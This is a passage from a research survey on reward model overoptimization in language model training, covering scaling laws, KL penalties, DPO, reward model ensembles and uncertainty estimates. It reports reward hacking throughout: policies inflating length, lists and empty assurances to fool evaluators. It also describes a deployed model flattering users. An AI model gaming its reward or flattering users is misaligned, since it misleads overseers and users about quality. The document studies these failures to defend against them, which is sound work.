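The formula gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the n samples rarely include the same answer twice, which is usually the case with long answers.

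### The rise and fall of the gold score

As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score over the starting policy with two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

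With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain there is 1.25, half of what it would be without the β term. The gain returns to zero at a KL divergence of 25, but reaching that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so in practice best-of-n would lose only part of its gain.

Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the policy the last step produced. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the second formula peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. The formula cannot be right very close to zero divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

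Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Here are some of the answers a proxy with 12 million parameters picked as n grew.

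| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer was among the first ten samples, but the proxy scored a tornado much higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the proxy's scores imply a 66% chance that the gold model would also score the tornado higher.

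### Why random noise is not enough

The simplest explanation for the gap between the two scores is that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both parts are normally distributed with a mean of zero, then

expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 1.5. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold score, the expected gold score is 0.75. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same selection effect makes an agent overrate the action with the highest estimate among ten equally good ones.

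But the fraction is always positive. With equal variances, raising the proxy score from 3 to 6 raises the expected gold score from 1.5 to 3. This kind of noise makes the proxy score too high, but it can't make the gold score fall. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies must have had some other kind of error.

One possible explanation is that the reward model's score contains rare but enormous errors. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the score is accurate, except that a glitch adds 100 to 1,000 points to one answer in 10,000. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is rarely a glitched one, and is about 2.5 points better than average. With 100,000 answers, the highest-scoring one nearly always has the glitch, so its quality is close to average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the error is independent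 of quality and has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings quality back to its starting level. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, quality keeps rising.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score very highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the starting policy by more than 13 nats but raise its average score by less than 0.03. Rare, enormous errors are therefore an unlikely explanation for these two models, although the test measured the tails of the scores, not the errors.

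Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that optimization takes the language model's answers outside the proxy's training data. Suppose the training pairs contained answers of up to 200 words, and the longer answer was always better. The proxy may learn that length is good and give its highest scores to answers of 1,000 words, when people would have preferred 200. This error grows as the policy moves in the direction that the proxy rewards, so it can outweigh the real improvement. The researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

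They attribute most of β to errors of this kind, and the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise. This is their interpretation of the curves' shape. They did not measure the proxy's error separately on familiar and unfamiliar answers.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

In the best-of-n formula, the peak gain is α²/4β. Halving β in the example above would double the peak from 1.25 to 2.5 and move it from 6.25 to 25 nats. Gao and colleagues found that both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and that larger proxies reached higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across proxy sizes and vary only β.

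More preference data also raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Making four training passes over the same 2,000 comparisons hardly helped, while training on 8,000 different comparisons did. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

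In a comparison of two language models, the larger, with 6 billion parameters, did not exploit the proxy faster than the smaller. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

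Developers can also collect new labels on the optimized model's answers and train a new reward model. If the total distance d is split evenly among k successive reward models, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of

βd · log k

In the illustration with β = 0.4, using four reward models in turn instead of one would raise the gain at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New labels correct the reward model much as trying an overrated action corrects an online agent's value estimate. They reduce errors caused by moving outside the training data, but not those caused by ordinary noise.

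### What a KL penalty does

Most developers subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the language model close to its starting point:

average score − λ · KL

A larger λ, the weight on the KL penalty, keeps the policy closer to the initial model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other experiments without a penalty.

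The policy that maximizes the penalized score has a known form:

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · exp(score / λ)

If the proxy overrates an answer by 2 points, the answer's weight relative to correctly scored ones is too high by a factor of exp(2/λ), which is about 7 for λ = 1, 55 for λ = 0.5 and 3,000 for λ = 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this exponential form to show how a weaker penalty amplifies reward errors. The penalty shares a weakness with conservative Q-learning, because it depends on how improbable an answer was at the start and not on whether its score is wrong.

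Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the highest average score any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm, fell well short. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 10 nats is not equally risky for both methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

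Other penalties may do better. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that lowers the values of responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In an experiment with a gold reward model based on Llama3-8B and a small proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons, PPO overoptimized the proxy, while the proxy and gold scores both rose throughout the run with the new method.

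### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also a reward model and makes errors. In the riddle above, it scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels. They did not measure how far people's labels can depart from what people want, for instance when a labeller prefers an answer that only looks right. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which would hide part of the error.

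Experiments with people suggest that the rise and fall is not an artefact of the gold model. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), crowdworkers labelled the training data and judged the optimized models. As the models' proxy scores increased, their win rate in these comparisons rose at first and then fell.

The choice of artificial labeller matters, however. When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the crowdworkers as both labeller and judge, the fall disappeared, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The fall returned when the researchers used a pool of 13 varied artificial labellers and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. They suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse. Inconsistency can't be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues used labels with no random noise and their gold scores still fell.

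### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the recorded preferences themselves, using the model's own probabilities as an implicit reward:

λ · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Training raises this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

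The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, most of the largest models peaked within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest were less prone to it, especially with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curves, but the win rate still fell.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't establish which formula is right.

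Training statistics were of little use for predicting poor summaries. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had no visible relationship with summary quality.

One cause is that the preferences leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO objective only requires the trained model to do the same. The model can fully satisfy it by giving A and B 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and C 98%. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with a single recorded preference, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

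### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best possible gain in gold score from M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most K is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold score and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even someone who knew the gold score of each relevant answer could at most pick the best one, and the highest of many normally distributed scores grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

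If one answer in 1,000 is relevant, 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 nats does not raise that limit. Doubling the data raises the limit by only 5% and the useful KL divergence by about 0.7 nats, which is roughly how much doubling n in best-of-n sampling increases the KL divergence. The theory gives an upper limit on the gain but does not predict how much the gold score falls when optimization goes too far.

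Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which is right. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. With the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M. The pattern also held when the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels.

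Developers could use a rule like this to decide when to stop optimizing, without measuring the proxy's uncertainty. But it describes averages, so it can't show which answers the proxy overrates. It also hasn't been tested with human preferences or with language models trained with reinforcement learning. A separate question is whether disagreement between several reward models predicts the fall.

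### Evidence from deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

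OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation of why an update made its model sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes that together these weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Results on the usual tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

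This fits overoptimization in the broad sense, because training on imperfect measures of quality produced a worse model while those measures looked fine. It is much weaker evidence that a reward model overrated unfamiliar answers. OpenAI published no curve of reward against an independent measure of quality, so outsiders cannot tell whether quality first rose and then fell during training. OpenAI had also changed the mix of rewards, which could make the model more sycophantic even with little optimization. Users also rated the update well, so a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly might have encouraged the same behaviour. That problem is closer to the gap between how people label answers and what they want, which the experiments with a gold model leave out.

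In a later case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

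Here OpenAI compared the reward's scores directly, which it did not report doing for GPT-4o. The reward favoured an irrelevant feature, which training amplified. The feature also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where this reward did not apply, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples. The account does not show that overall quality fell, or that the scores were less accurate for unfamiliar answers. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

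## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models may limit overoptimization. If its members make different mistakes, most of them will give a lower score to an answer that one member overrates, and developers can train on a cautious combination of the scores.

### Disagreement among copies of one language model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among the members of an ensemble shows where a reward model is wrong. They started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each whole network on a different random half of a set of human choices between two summaries.

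The first experiment used disagreement for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label. If disagreement shows what the ensemble has not yet learned, labels for the pairs with the most disagreement should improve it more than labels for random pairs. A reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons that the program picked from about 93,000 was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

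This could mean that all the pairs were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving ran a second test in which they knew the right answers. They used a reward model trained on all the human data as an oracle, drew new labels at random from its predicted probabilities, and trained an ensemble on part of this data. They then measured how far each of the ensemble's predictions was from the oracle's. The correlation between disagreement and error rose with the size of the ensemble but never exceeded 0.36, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error.

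Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the ensemble predicts a 70% chance that the first summary will be preferred in each of 1,000 pairs. In half of the pairs 90% of people prefer the first summary, and in the other half only 50% do. The first summary wins 700 of the 1,000 comparisons, so calibration is perfect even though every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. If all the members predict 70% for every pair, they never disagree, so disagreement reveals none of these errors. Optimization also stops the errors from cancelling, because it favours the summaries that the ensemble overrates.

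Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained language model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to its pretrained state, but that also keeps the members close to each other. They suggested pretraining several language models separately. They thought thousands of members might also be enough, judging by how the correlation grew with ensemble size.

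### Five reward models and a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got much better results when they optimized a language model against an ensemble. They repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, since human labellers often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data.

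They compared three ways of combining the scores:

mean: the average score

worst case: the lowest score

variance-penalized: average − λ · variance

Suppose the five proxies score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5. The mean rule chooses the first answer, whose mean is 3. Both cautious rules choose the second, because the first answer's lowest score is 2 and its variance of 4 lowers its penalized score to 1 when λ = 0.5. If all five proxies had scored the first answer 7, every rule would have chosen it.

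With best-of-n sampling, the researchers drew up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The gold score never fell under either cautious rule. Under the mean rule, it fell with noisy labels but not with clean ones. The final gold scores for ensembles were up to about 30% higher than those for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels.

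Reinforcement learning with PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the fall in the gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the fall and left the final score almost unchanged. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Ensembles of four or five reward models provided most of the benefit.

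Disagreement among the members was a partial warning sign in these runs. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized their mean, but only by about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. Optimizing the mean had therefore moved the policy towards answers that the members disagreed about, and the penalty limited this shift. These figures are averages over many answers, and Coste and colleagues did not test whether the answers with the highest variance had the largest errors.

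### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried the remedy that Gleave and Irving had suggested. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preferences. In the third, the reward measured whether a summary of a news article was consistent with its source.

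The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their scores differed much more on summaries that one of the models had selected as the best of many. A random summary scored 0.67 on average, while a model's favorite out of 64 received an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a model from another pretraining run scored the summary. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining.

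Combining the scores raised a technical problem. Reward models learn only score differences, so one member's scores might all be about 100 points higher than another's. The lowest score would then never come from the first member, whatever it had learned. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training of each preference-based reward model:

η · (r₁ + r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers in a pair, and η is a small constant. The penalty pulls r₁ + r₂ towards zero, which brings the ensemble members' scores to about the same level.

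The researchers then compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds and ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A larger reward model judged the chosen summaries against those of the starting policy. When the largest models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, with ensembles averaging their members' scores, the win rate was 90% for pretraining ensembles, 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single models. When they chose the best of 32 answers in the assistant task, the rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, respectively. The method of combining scores made little difference, and averaging was usually the best or close to it.

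The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries after training with three strengths of KL penalty, from strongest to weakest. The ensembles use the mean rule.

| Reward used in training | Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million, fine-tuning ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
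| 220 million, pretraining ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million, single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, fine-tuning ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million, pretraining ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion, single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion, fine-tuning ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion, pretraining ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

At the middle size, the weakest penalty lowered the score for single models and fine-tuning ensembles but raised it for the pretraining ensemble. At the smallest size, the score fell even with the pretraining ensemble. At the largest size, pretraining and fine-tuning ensembles did about equally well.

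These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles and could share their errors. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences, to judge the answers, they found more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved farther.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how training changed the answers. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the model was trained against the pretraining ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post, although people had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer. On the news task, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, probably because a vague summary is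 less likely to contradict the article.

Training against the individual members had similar effects. The researchers conclude that all the members gave these changes higher scores, so combining their scores could not prevent them. The evidence is weaker for lists, which rose to about half of all answers for only three of the five members. The researchers also measured the style of the answers rather than what people thought of them, and some of the longer summaries may have been better. But the human preferences give little support for changes this large.

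Their explanation is that ensembles are not distance-aware. Members tend to disagree about close decisions within the training data, but far from the data they may all extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose the training summaries have up to 50 words, and five reward models have learned to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per word. They score a 200-word summary about 3 points higher than a 50-word one, even if the extra words are worthless. The standard deviation of these increases is only about 0.2, too small to offset the error. Critics with similar gradients fail the same way when a robot pushes harder than it did in the data, and independently trained Go programs all misjudged looped groups.

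### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The results of the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, and quality fell in some reinforcement-learning runs with a weak KL penalty or none. They differ mainly on whether an ensemble can remove the problem entirely.

The data probably explain much of this. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random to add noise, which favours no particular style of answer. The resulting errors are likely to differ between members and partly cancel, and the ensembles did help most when labels were noisy. Human preferences, however, contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every member can learn and exaggerate. The gold model may also have hidden some failures, for instance if it scored lists as highly as the proxies did.

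The more favourable result in that study probably arose because the ensemble members shared fewer errors that the policy could exploit on the synthetic task. Greater diversity cannot explain it, because the members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the less effective kind of variation.

With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues optimized much harder than Eisenstein and colleagues, going up to 12,500 samples instead of 64, or about 8.4 nats instead of 3.2. But with reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000, roughly until the policy stopped changing. The step counts are not directly comparable, but longer training gives a policy more time to find errors that all the ensemble members share.

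### A KL penalty that depends on disagreement

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make the KL penalty stronger for answers whose scores are less reliable. They multiply it by the ensemble's variance σ² for each answer:

average score − σ² · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

The penalty for making an answer ten times as likely is 9.2 points if the variance is 4, but only 1.2 points if it is 0.5. The policy can therefore move further from its starting point towards answers that the ensemble members agree on than towards answers they disagree on.

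The researchers tested this with ten reward models of 2 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They trained 80 small language models with the usual penalty and 80 with the new one, then scored the results with a larger reward model. The average scores were 0.31 and 0.34, too close to tell apart, but the share of runs that ended below the starting policy fell from 29% to 5% with the new penalty.

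In six further tests, a prompted language model gave each answer a range of scores instead. The new penalty reduced the risk in all six, in one case from 36% to 7% and in another only from 48% to 41%. The researchers drew the noisy training scores from the stated range and defined its midpoint as the true score, which made the uncertainty estimate correct by construction. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether such estimates can be trusted.

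The theory behind the method makes a similar assumption, that each score equals the true reward plus independent noise with a mean of zero. Shared errors violate this assumption. If all ten members share the same upward error on an answer and their scores have a variance of 0.05, making that answer ten times as likely adds a penalty of about 0.1 points. Agreement on a mistake would then weaken the KL penalty exactly where it is needed.

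### Small heads on a shared model

Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to the survey in *RewardUQ* (2026). Because running several full language models takes a lot of compute, many researchers share one pretrained model among the members and train only a small part of each member separately. This part can be a single output layer, a slightly larger network called a head, or a set of small adjustments to the shared weights called a LoRA adapter.

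Evidence is mixed on how much worse reward model ensembles perform when their members share a network body. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output layers on one reward model reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), however, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented overoptimization better than ensembles of output layers. Critics with a shared network body failed in the robot mazes, and reward models may have the same problem. If the shared features barely distinguish a helpful list from an empty one, the output layers will not disagree much about how to score the empty one.

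*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) returned to active learning, using an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. Thirty language models answered each prompt, the ensemble scored the answers, and a selection rule picked two for a judge to compare. The researchers then trained new models on the resulting preferences. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain comparison raised a language model's average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. For reward models, the gains were 0.297 and 0.278 respectively, a difference within the paper's margin for random variation.

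Rules that selected pairs with a large gap in quality between the two answers did much better, raising the language model's score by 0.120 to 0.127 and the reward model's by 0.312 to 0.339. These rules also use the ensemble's uncertainty, but Melikidze and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gap, which gives a clearer training signal than two answers of similar quality. As in Gleave and Irving's first experiment, uncertain pairs were not especially useful to label, though this result does not measure how well the uncertainty tracked the ensemble's errors.

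### How much independent evidence an ensemble holds

Like a critic's error, an evaluator's error on an answer has a part that all the evaluators share, c, and a part of its own, u. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how each part affects the ensemble. If the parts are independent of one another, the variance of the error in the average score of J evaluators is

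Var(c) + Var(u) / J

and their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores, is

Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

The second formula does not include the shared error. With five evaluators, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 1, the average has an error variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If Var(c) is 4 and Var(u) is 0.25, the evaluators agree more, with an expected disagreement of 0.2, but their average is more often badly wrong, with an error variance of 4.05.

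Analyzing the scores alone cannot correct an error that every reward model in the ensemble shares. If every model scores an answer 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better. Developers need evidence of quality from outside the ensemble to tell the two cases apart.

Selection makes the shared error matter more. Afrin and Shihab show that when errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest score among K answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. Here v is the error variance of the average score. In the first example, with K = 64, this limit is 4.1 points for one evaluator and 3.2 for five, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 2.9.

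A common summary is the effective number of evaluators, which is how many independent ones would give an equally reliable average:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, five reward models had to pick a correct solution from 32 attempts at a school mathematics problem. Averaging their scores raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over single models, and no other way of combining the scores was measurably better than the plain average. The language model that wrote the solutions was so weak that only 3% of its attempts were correct, which limits how far this result applies.

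Studies of language models that act as judges report similar numbers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.8 independent ones.

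Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and varying the family, prompt or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model against such a panel. They asked an evaluator whether each solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and used the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of answering "yes" as the reward. When the language model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the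 only logical one.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, each from a different model family. Accuracy again rose and then collapsed. The rewards were log probabilities, so a single confident "no" lowered the average sharply. If three evaluators put the probability at 99% and one at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 31%. The language model still found phrases that led most of the evaluators to approve wrong answers. The evaluators were general-purpose models answering a question, not reward models trained on preferences, but their separate pretraining should have made them more diverse than an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed.

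Providing a small share of the true answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and gave it the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

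## Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model

Several methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, which avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble. Some calculate how well the training data determine a particular answer's score, and others train the model to predict a range of scores.

### A Laplace approximation over the fine-tuned weights

A Laplace approximation can supply the error bar for a reward model fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, gives the covariance of the bell-shaped distribution around the adapter's adjustments as

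Σ = (F + cI)⁻¹

F measures how quickly the fit to the training data gets worse as the adjustments change. The constant c limits the variance of adjustments that the data hardly affect. The variance of an answer's score is then

Λ = gᵀΣg

where g lists how much the score changes with each adjustment. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, subtract either k√Λ or kΛ from the score, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

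Suppose the score depends only on length, at an estimated 0.02 points per word, and the standard deviation of this weight is 0.004. A 50-word answer then scores 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a 1,000-word answer scores 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.8 and 16, so a longer answer always scores higher. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.96 and 4, and the penalized score peaks at 625 words.

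Both penalties account for uncertainty about the slope of the straight line, but not about whether a straight line is right. If people prefer longer answers only up to 200 words and the training data contain nothing longer, a hundred times as much data would cut the standard deviation at 1,000 words from 4 to 0.4, but the score of 20 would be just as wrong. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out more generally that the reward model that best fits one policy's answers may not best fit another's. Training can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data.

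Yang and colleagues tested the method with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a proxy of 70 million, drawing 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With best-of-n sampling and no penalty, the gold score eventually fell. Both penalties improved the score, and adding them to an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone. However, the combined method assumes that the ensemble members' errors are independent, so shared errors make its error bars too narrow.

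The average penalty grew as n increased, as a useful error bar should. But Yang and colleagues did not compare each answer's error bar with its actual error. One of their overoptimized answers, which repeats "ensure quality and quality", has a proxy score of 7.1 but a gold score of −0.9. A direct test would be to check whether answers like this one get especially wide error bars.

### Distance in the last layer's features

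A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of internal features, e, by a list of weights to get the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how far an answer's features lie from those in the preference data:

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + the sum of eeᵀ over all answers in the data

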